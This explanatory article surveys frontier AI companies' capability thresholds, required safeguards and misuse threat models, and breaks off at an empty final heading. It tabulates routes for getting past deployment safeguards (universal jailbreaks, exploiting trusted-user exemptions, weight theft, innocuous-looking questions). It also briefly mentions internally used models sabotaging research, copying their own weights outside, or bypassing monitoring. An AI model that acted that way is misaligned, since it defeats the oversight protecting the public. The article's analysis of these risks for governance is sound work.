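# Required Safeguards Tied to AI Capability Thresholds, and the Threat Modelling of Catastrophic Misuse

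## What capability thresholds and required safeguards are

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A required safeguard is a protection that the model's developer must have in place once the model reaches that level. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable models have published policies that pair the two. These policies deal mainly with catastrophic harms. The companies' ordinary usage rules cover fraud, spam and other everyday abuse.

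An if-then rule links a capability threshold to its required safeguards. If a model can do X, protections Y must be in place before step Z, which is usually release to customers or further training. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, includes the condition that the developer delays the step if the protections are not ready. Without that condition, the rule would commit the developer to little more than trying to have them ready.

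### An example: help with a biological weapon

Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and fewer still also want to use one. A sufficiently capable model could give anyone with access to it the advice a human expert would, which would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack.

The Carnegie Endowment's primer turns this worry into an if-then rule. The rule applies if a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The primer's notes roughly define this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant experience, and suggest that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice,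 and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model can give such advice.

The rule also depends on facts unrelated to AI. If controls on key materials and equipment were tight enough, even someone with expert advice might be unable to build such a weapon, and the same model would be much less dangerous.

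Companies have adopted rules close to this one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (separate models that scan requests or answers and can block them), control who may bypass those classifiers, regularly try to break the protections, and maintain security measures against theft.

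### The main terms

Catastrophic misuse is very large-scale harm that a person causes deliberately with a model's help. Companies disagree about how large the harm must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no figure and speaks of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people and did little economic damage would therefore meet only OpenAI's lower threshold.

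A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and where the AI model would help them. It comes before the threshold because it gives the reason for where to set it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Google DeepMind's method. The company first identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then sets its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of those paths. If lack of know-how is what stops most would-be attackers, the developer should test how well the model supplies it, but a model's knowledge adds less risk if what stops them is a lack of materials.

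Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that repeats information found in any library provides very little uplift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. A fixed year keeps the baseline the same for each new model. If developers compared each new model only with products already on sale, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single comparison showing it.

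Safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards protect against harmful use by people who have access to the model. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring conversations for signs that someone is preparing an attack. Security safeguards protect against theft of the model, especially its weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. Deployment safeguards depend on security because someone who holds the weights can undo refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer explains. Anyone can also do this if the developer publishes the weights. The rule might therefore forbid open release of a model past the biological threshold, though the primer leaves that question undecided because open models also have large benefits.

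Some thresholds require only one of the two groups of safeguards. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security, but no additional safeguards against misuse by customers, when a model could speed up AI research to a specified degree.

### Why capability is the trigger

A company could instead tie the same protections to the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but an unreliable guide to danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". A dangerous ability could therefore appear in a model that took little more training than its harmless predecessor. OpenAI also notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in law, whereas its document for regulators does.

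Size can still signal when to test a model. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw computation) of the last model it had fully assessed. It also carried one out when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Neither condition alone determined which protections the model needed.

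A rule that required the same protections at every release would burden the developer of a harmless model as heavily as the developer of a dangerous one. It could also fail to cover a model that became dangerous later, since developers and users keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its main training ends.

Anthropic reasoned that tying safeguards to capability would let it concentrate its strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and leave others more freedom. Carnegie Endowment's primer adds a political advantage. People who expect dangerous models soon can support the rule because it would soon require serious protections, while people who doubt that such models will ever arrive would expect it to require little beyond testing. A stated threshold also lets a company's security and safeguards teams plan ahead, which matters when the protections take longer to build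 than the model.

The drawback of capability thresholds is that ability is much harder to measure than computation. According to the primer, testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a given dangerous ability. Developers can allow for this by acting when tests show that a threshold is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

### Two gates: before deployment and before further training

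Step Z in the rule can be either deployment or further training, and a policy may require different protections for each. Deployment means putting a model into use, most obviously by releasing it to customers. Further training means continuing to build the model or building a stronger one.

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards against misuse before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at Critical, and it committed to halting further development of such a model until it had.

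Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to meet both its deployment standard and its security standard before releasing a model past the relevant weapons threshold, but considered the security standard sufficient to continue training models of comparable or greater ability. The difference makes sense if the main danger during training is theft, because outside customers cannot yet misuse the model.

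Theft is only part of the danger before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the industry's reliance on tests just before launch. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly put the buyer at risk, but an AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Employees might secretly misuse it. A model used for the company's own work might also pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test run after months of internal use is too late to prevent harm done during that time.

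METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end customers' misuse of a model by withdrawing it, but the weights remain and can still be stolen. This explains why the Carnegie example restricts storage as well as use. OpenAI's framework partly covers internal use. A model at the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale deployment inside the company.

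Until 2026, the second gate was mostly a provision for the future. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. This requirement, which OpenAI offered as an early guideline, is broader because it would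 apply even where no one had found that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Where the policies came from and how common they are

METR introduced the general idea in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, and the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three companies have since revised their policies. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on another revision.

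Other developers followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, when METR last updated its comparison of these policies, twelve companies had published one. METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
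| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

More companies have promised safeguards than have defined the capability thresholds meant to trigger them. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA promised deployment safeguards but, on METR's reading, did not state which capability levels would require new ones. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had the whole if-then rule, with thresholds, deployment and security safeguards, and conditions for halting both development and deployment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories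 that had published nothing comparable, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The count shows which elements a policy contains but does not measure how demanding they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but judged them to have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. METR's figures also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the industry.

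These policies began as voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still described its own as "a voluntary framework" in December 2026, although California and the European Union now also impose some legal duties. Each company writes its own thresholds and applies them to its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, may accept or reject the advice. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The people who decide whether a model may go ahead therefore work for the company that would profit from it. The Carnegie Endowment's primer favours if-then rules but warns against expecting voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and it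 treats the early policies as prototypes for regulation.

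## Writing a threshold that triggers safeguards

Because each company writes its own thresholds, a model that needs new safeguards at one company might need none at another. The differences depend on a few sentences in which each company has to describe a future model clearly enough for staff to recognise it once it exists.

The newest published definitions come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's date from April 2025 and have two levels, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser harm in April 2026. Google groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Anthropic's definitions come from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. They refer to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3),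 Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes classifiers, access controls and security measures.

| Company, domain and level | Threshold: the model... | Safeguards | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Misuse safeguards and security at OpenAI's High standard | Misuse safeguards before external deployment; security during development |
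| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the making of a biological threat | Not specified in the 2025 framework | Development halts until OpenAI specifies them |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | As for biological High, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour | As for biological High; misbehaviour safeguards before large-scale internal deployment |
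| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not specified in the 2025 framework | Development halts until OpenAI specifies them |
| Google, CBRN, Tracked | gives people with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Misuse safeguards in proportion to the risk; adequate security | Misuse safeguards before external deployment; security also for further development |
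| Google, CBRN, CCL | gives the same people uplift that adds expected harm at a severe scale | Misuse safeguards with a safety case; Security Level 2+ or an adequate alternative | As for Tracked |
| Google, cyber, CCL | gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | As for the CBRN CCL | As for Tracked |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological, CB-1 | significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons with serious catastrophic potential | ASL-3 protections or better | Continuous; no gate named |
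| Anthropic, chemical and biological, CB-2 | can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, across more kinds of use | Continuous; no gate named |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | None | None |

### How OpenAI gets from severe harm to a threshold

OpenAI starts with the severe harm it wants to prevent: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms by other means. It then tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

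- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in harm as large as the definition requires.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) would not allow the same actor to cause the same harm at the same scale or cost.
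- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI found that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not, so OpenAI continues to study them but has set no High or Critical threshold for them, whereas Google's CBRN thresholds include them.

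OpenAI also removed persuasion, which its 2023 framework had covered, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the old Critical level had described content that could persuade almost anyone to act. Google, by contrast, has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The choice of criteria can therefore matter more than the wording of any threshold, because a capability that fails any criterion gets no threshold.

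In a tracked area, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model at the High level could make terrorist attacks with known agents more frequent, and a model at the Critical level could help create a new threat that might kill millions. In cybersecurity, the concern at the High level is mainly the volume of familiar attacks, and at the Critical level it is attacks that defenders could not predict.

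OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats can be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model much stronger in chemistry than in biology could therefore cross the threshold without the main tests showing it.

### The level Google added

Google's two CBRN thresholds concern the same people and differ mainly in the size of the harm. Before April 2026, a model that could help with a smaller attack, but not a severe one, would not have crossed a CBRN threshold. Under version 3.1, Google must assess the remaining risk of such a model, and an internal governance body must accept that risk before external release. Staff must also write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), but only if the model reaches the Critical Capability Level.

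Google did not add a Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks, though it may add more levels as its threat modelling develops. Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, none of Google's misuse thresholds stops development. Once a model passes one, adequate security is the only condition on developing it further. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees.

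Google's glossary gives no figure for "significant" or "severe", so the boundary between the two levels depends on judgement. "Additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the additional expected harm. For example, if a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the additional expected harm is 0.001 × 100,000, or 100 deaths a year. The model has probably crossed the threshold under the first reading, but 100 deaths may not be enough under the second.

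### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

CB-1 covers known weapons, and Anthropic has not changed its wording since February 2026. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. CB-2 covers new weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May.

Under Anthropic's February wording (version 3.0), a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, obtain and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team could complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of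 only a few hundred. Footnotes specify that the team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes, and that the baseline for comparison is the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic made the change ["to better track the threat model of concern"]. The old wording did not identify what stopped a team from building a new weapon, so any significant help might count. The new wording identifies the obstacle, so evaluators can ask whether the model removes it. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8.

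That description is hard to accept in full, because the new wording covers a different set of models. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work but cannot replace a missing specialist could have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. In another respect the threshold became stricter, because the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far greater harm.

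The safeguards for CB-2 also come in two versions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists ASL-3 protections among the measures Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic recommends a higher standard at CB-2 for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

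### Whether to name the attacker

All three companies' chemical and biological thresholds describe the people a model would help, but OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds do not.

Naming the attacker helps evaluators decide whom to recruit for an experiment and helps the company decide how much security a model needs. Google's recommended Security Level 2+ builds on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google considers this enough for CBRN because the people who would gain most from the model's help probably couldn't carry out the most sophisticated thefts.

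Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Its main concern was that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests, than from a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out.

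A threshold that specifies the type of attacker can also leave some cases uncovered. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers models that help novices make known threats, and its Critical threshold covers models that help experts make new ones. Neither clearly applies to a model that helps only experts, and only with known threats. OpenAI may consider the added danger small because experts need less help, but such a model could still help them work faster or more reliably.

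The case for leaving the attacker out of the definition is stronger for cyberattacks. If a model can run an entire operation by itself, the skill of the person who starts it matters much less. The model might even act without such a person, and OpenAI's framework includes the possibility that a model could bypass the company's own monitoring. But a definition that leaves out the attacker gives less guidance on security. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong cyber capabilities, yet recommends the same Security Level 2+. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and it judges that stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation.

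### Ability or uplift

A company can define a threshold by a model's ability alone or by its uplift, which is how much the model helps someone compared with a baseline. Google uses uplift for all its misuse thresholds, and its baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023. Anthropic's baseline is slightly more lenient because any help that the 2023 models already gave does not count.

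Uplift is closer to what the rule is meant to address, the harm a model adds. But measuring uplift requires a comparison group, and a fixed baseline gets harder to recreate each year. People who take part in a study in late 2026 may have learned some of their science from AI, even if they can't use it during the test.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber depends only on what the model can do. Evaluators can give the model a set of well-defended systems and see whether it breaks into them, without recruiting human participants. Such a test does not show whether attackers could have done the same without the model. OpenAI addresses part of this problem earlier, by applying its "net new" criterion when deciding whether to track a risk.

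Under Google's fixed baseline, competitors' models do not affect whether a Google model has crossed a threshold, but Google may consider them when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. If companies reason this way one after another, they could gradually make dangerous capabilities widely available, which a fixed baseline should prevent.

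### Test scores or descriptions

A test score would be the simplest threshold to apply, because anyone could check whether a model had reached it and the company would have little room to argue. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance, but the company abandoned this approach in October 2024. Predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model was dangerous. The most accurate tests also changed too often for Anthropic's board to approve each one beforehand.

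Anthropic's first year under its policy shows the difficulty. It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with tasks it thought were better, then found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute reached a threshold. Anthropic found that its methods could not predict this margin with confidence, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish it.

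Since then, Anthropic has described the dangerous ability in words and required its staff to argue that a model is far enough from it. Version 3.0 went further and replaced the fixed lists of controls for future capability levels with a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

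OpenAI also writes its thresholds as descriptions, and uses tests to indicate when a model may have reached them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the website GreaterWrong, notes that the framework contains almost nothing about those tests, so readers must look for them in the documents OpenAI publishes with each model. The post expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, the only category that triggers safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. It also objects that OpenAI has not stated a level of assurance, meaning how confident it must be in its conclusions, and says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without one.

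Google combines the two approaches. It describes each Critical Capability Level in words and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below it, based on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google must examine how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, so a test score can prompt this review but doesn't decide its outcome. The arrangement is still fairly loose because Google may raise the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is far from dangerous.

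### How many levels to have

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in the 2025 version, explaining that it wanted "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". On this reasoning, a level is useful only if reaching it obliges the company to act.

The objection to cutting the Low and Medium levels is that it removed a public warning. When a model moved from Low to Medium, outsiders could see that it was getting closer to High, even if OpenAI did not have to add any protections. With two levels, a model far below High has the same status as one just below it. OpenAI still publishes its findings with each frontier release, but outsiders have to interpret the test results themselves to find signs of progress.

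Google's Tracked Capability Level may meet both concerns. It lies below the main threshold, so it gives earlier notice, and it carries its own requirements. Anthropic tried something similar in 2024 with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It had treated this ability as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but decided that the level it had chosen was not dangerous enough to need them. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", where a model would need more tests and the company would prepare its safeguards faster.

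More levels also mean more boundaries to define and test. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached that level. It had found that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into a single series of steps, because a model may advance faster in one area than in another.

### When the wording is too vague

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The best-documented example is its threshold for AI research, which it had tried to make precise. Version 3.0 set this threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, or only doubling researchers' productivity.

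The two differ greatly because doubling research work does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities and gave an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Making two years of progress in one year would then mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

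Within months, a further question came up about whether AI would cross the threshold if it sped up research dramatically while other obstacles slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. In July, Anthropic decided that it would not, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Although the definition contained a number, it had needed two revisions in less than five months.

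The weapons thresholds contain fewer numbers. Anthropic does not say how much help is "significant" under CB-1, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's primer was more specific, suggesting that a 10 percent chance of success might be substantial.

Vague wording causes the most trouble when a model is close to the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its earlier AI research threshold, it had to make judgements "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for all its more capable models. Applying a safeguard anyway is a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, provided the safeguard is not too disruptive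 to apply early, and a report is much less disruptive than a halt to development.

A strict definition can loosen when a company restates it in plain language. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber requires a model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention". When OpenAI explained in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the threshold, it described a model that could do this "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional human help would fit the explanation but not the original definition. OpenAI may not have intended a difference, but the wording could matter for a borderline model.

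Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked OpenAI's planned revision of its safety rules to models approaching or reaching Critical levels, which the company had defined before any model was near them. OpenAI wants the new version to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. At Anthropic, disputes over wording go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

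## Threat modelling: who might misuse the model, and how

A company's choice of threshold depends on who it expects to misuse the model. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to people with basic technical backgrounds because the company thinks a model could raise novices to the level of experts. If most attackers were already experts, both the threshold and the safeguards would be aimed at the wrong people.

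Companies publish only part of their threat models, because a complete one could help attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, one for existing weapons and one for new ones.

### What a threat model contains

A misuse threat model begins with a threat actor, meaning a person or group that might cause the harm. The actor's skill and resources show what they could do without AI, and so how much a model would add. Their intent matters because few of the many people who could cause mass casualties want to. Their access, which might be an ordinary account, a trusted job or a stolen copy of the weights, determines which safeguards they would have to get past.

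The next part of a threat model is the harm, with an estimate of its size and likelihood. The misuse pathway links the actor to the harm, and public documents describe it only in broad stages, such as planning an attack, making or obtaining a weapon, and using it.

A model would help an attacker most at the pathway's bottleneck, the stage where attackers are most likely to fail, so developers most need tests and safeguards there. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing the first stage, 10 percent for the second and 50 percent for the third, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of completing all three. A model that raised the first stage to 90 percent would raise the total only to 4.5 percent, but one that raised the second stage to 50 percent would raise it to 12.5 percent.

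The last part lists assumptions that could change the conclusion. One concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and find hard to write down. If a lack of this skill stops most attackers, a model's written advice may not help them much. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, and that the company is unsure how skilled the attackers would be.

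Anthropic focuses on a few threat models because it thinks this produces better safeguards than analyzing many superficially. It prioritizes harms with high expected damage. For example, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a 1 percent yearly chance of an equally costly pandemic would have an expected cost of $160 billion a year. Anthropic also considers whether AI adds a risk that other technologies do not, whether past events make the attack credible, and whether there would be early warning signs.

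For now, these criteria exclude nuclear and radiological weapons from the report. Anthropic thinks materials are a bigger obstacle to building these weapons than knowledge, although it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. It also ranks biological weapons that could start a pandemic above chemical weapons, because a chemical catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to detect them.

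### Known weapons: attackers who need months of help

Anthropic's first threat model concerns individuals or groups with fairly modest resources who want to commit mass murder, whatever their motive. Such people have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks have caused limited casualties. A capable model might change this by giving novices guidance well beyond what they could find on the public internet. Anthropic is very uncertain how much such guidance would raise the likelihood of an attack. It regards even a modest increase as a high priority, because defences against these weapons are hard to build and there may be no early warning.

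Anthropic's central assumption is that making a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. Someone who got a single question past the safeguards would therefore gain little. They would need a method that works on almost any relevant question without making the answers worse, so Anthropic worries most about highly effective universal jailbreaks.

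The assumption may be wrong, because a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks long-term help would be far more useful, but it does not claim to be confident, and it has less faith in its safeguards if short conversations are enough. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's next report, argues that if only one or two specific problems are stopping an attacker, a single conversation might solve them.

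Another assumption is that attackers will want help with the topics that Anthropic's classifiers cover. The company describes this coverage as broad, but an attacker whose plan falls outside it might never trigger a block.

Anthropic then considered how an attacker could get months of help despite the safeguards. It identified eight routes and withheld one from publication.

| Route | Anthropic's view in February 2026 | What it requires of the safeguards |
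|---|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely route | Classifiers, a search for public jailbreaks, and quick repairs |
| Finds a universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but extensive red-teaming has found few, and most seem to make the model's answers worse | Repairs that also cover related weaknesses |
| Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely | Monitoring of black markets, and rewards that encourage finders to report jailbreaks to Anthropic |
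| Exploits a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers | Unlikely, though not implausible | Vetting, and monitoring of trusted users and leaked credentials |
| Steals the model's weights | Very difficult for most attackers | Security for the weights |
| Uses a stolen copy that another attacker has made available | Unlikely | Security for the weights, and action to shut down copies |
| Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
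| Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Unlikely | Classifiers that also cover related topics |

An attacker needs only one of these routes, so strong protection against most of them is of limited use if another is easy. Classifiers help against jailbreaks and disguised questions, but not against a trusted user whose account is exempt from them or a thief who runs a stolen copy without them.

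Anthropic's overall standard is that individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its models. In February, it concluded that its most capable models might have crossed the threshold for known weapons, that its safeguards met this standard, and that the remaining risk was "very low but not negligible".

### New weapons: expert teams and secret programmes

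Anthropic's second threat model concerns weapons engineered to be more damaging than anything seen before, including natural pandemics. The attackers are moderately well-resourced programmes, such as teams with expert backing. Treaties prohibit such weapons programmes, but Anthropic cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that some exist in secret. A model could help these programmes as a team of world-class experts would, by suggesting hypotheses and working on designs. If models become capable enough, Anthropic will also consider smaller groups and individuals.

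Someone would have to try to make such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still prioritised the threat because the damage could be so great.

This threat model is much less developed than the one for known weapons. In February, Anthropic had not worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most to an expert team, so it had no clear bottleneck on which to focus tests or safeguards. The only measure it listed against this threat was to keep monitoring what its models could do. It had not extended its classifiers to all the research such a team might ask about, because wider blocking could also hold back useful work in the life sciences. It was also unsure whether the risk could be made very low without unacceptable downsides for society.

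Anthropic rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The rating depended on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The next model could weaken the case for that rating even if the attackers and safeguards stayed the same.

### What changed in August 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives 14 August as the publication date of Anthropic's next Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. By then, the company had narrowed its threshold for new weapons to models that can replace scarce human experts. thezvi thought replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other ways a model might help.

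Anthropic also became less confident about known weapons. A news report on Webull said the company was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic now called the risk low and retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Later gains in capability can't explain the higher February rating, so Anthropic must have reassessed the same risk.

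The August report put probabilities on the three steps to a new weapon:

- **Attempt:** 1 to 10 percent for each threat actor.
- **Success:** 1 to 10 percent for each attempt, where success means a weapon much worse than COVID-19.
- **Use:** 5 to 20 percent per decade once the weapon exists, mostly through deliberate release.

Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. thezvi cites overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times higher, which would fit a world with about ten such actors.

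thezvi thought these numbers too low. Anthropic itself thinks secret programmes probably exist, so the first step may already have happened, and there are past examples of accidental release. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps. If a better model raised that chance from 5 to 10 percent, the overall risk would double. Even the top of Anthropic's range, 2 percent per decade, seemed to thezvi high enough to make this a very important risk to contain.

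In February, a critic could only dispute the phrase "highly unlikely", but the steps published in August let a critic accept Anthropic's estimate for success, reject its estimate for attempts, and calculate how much that changes the result.

### How OpenAI and Google describe attackers

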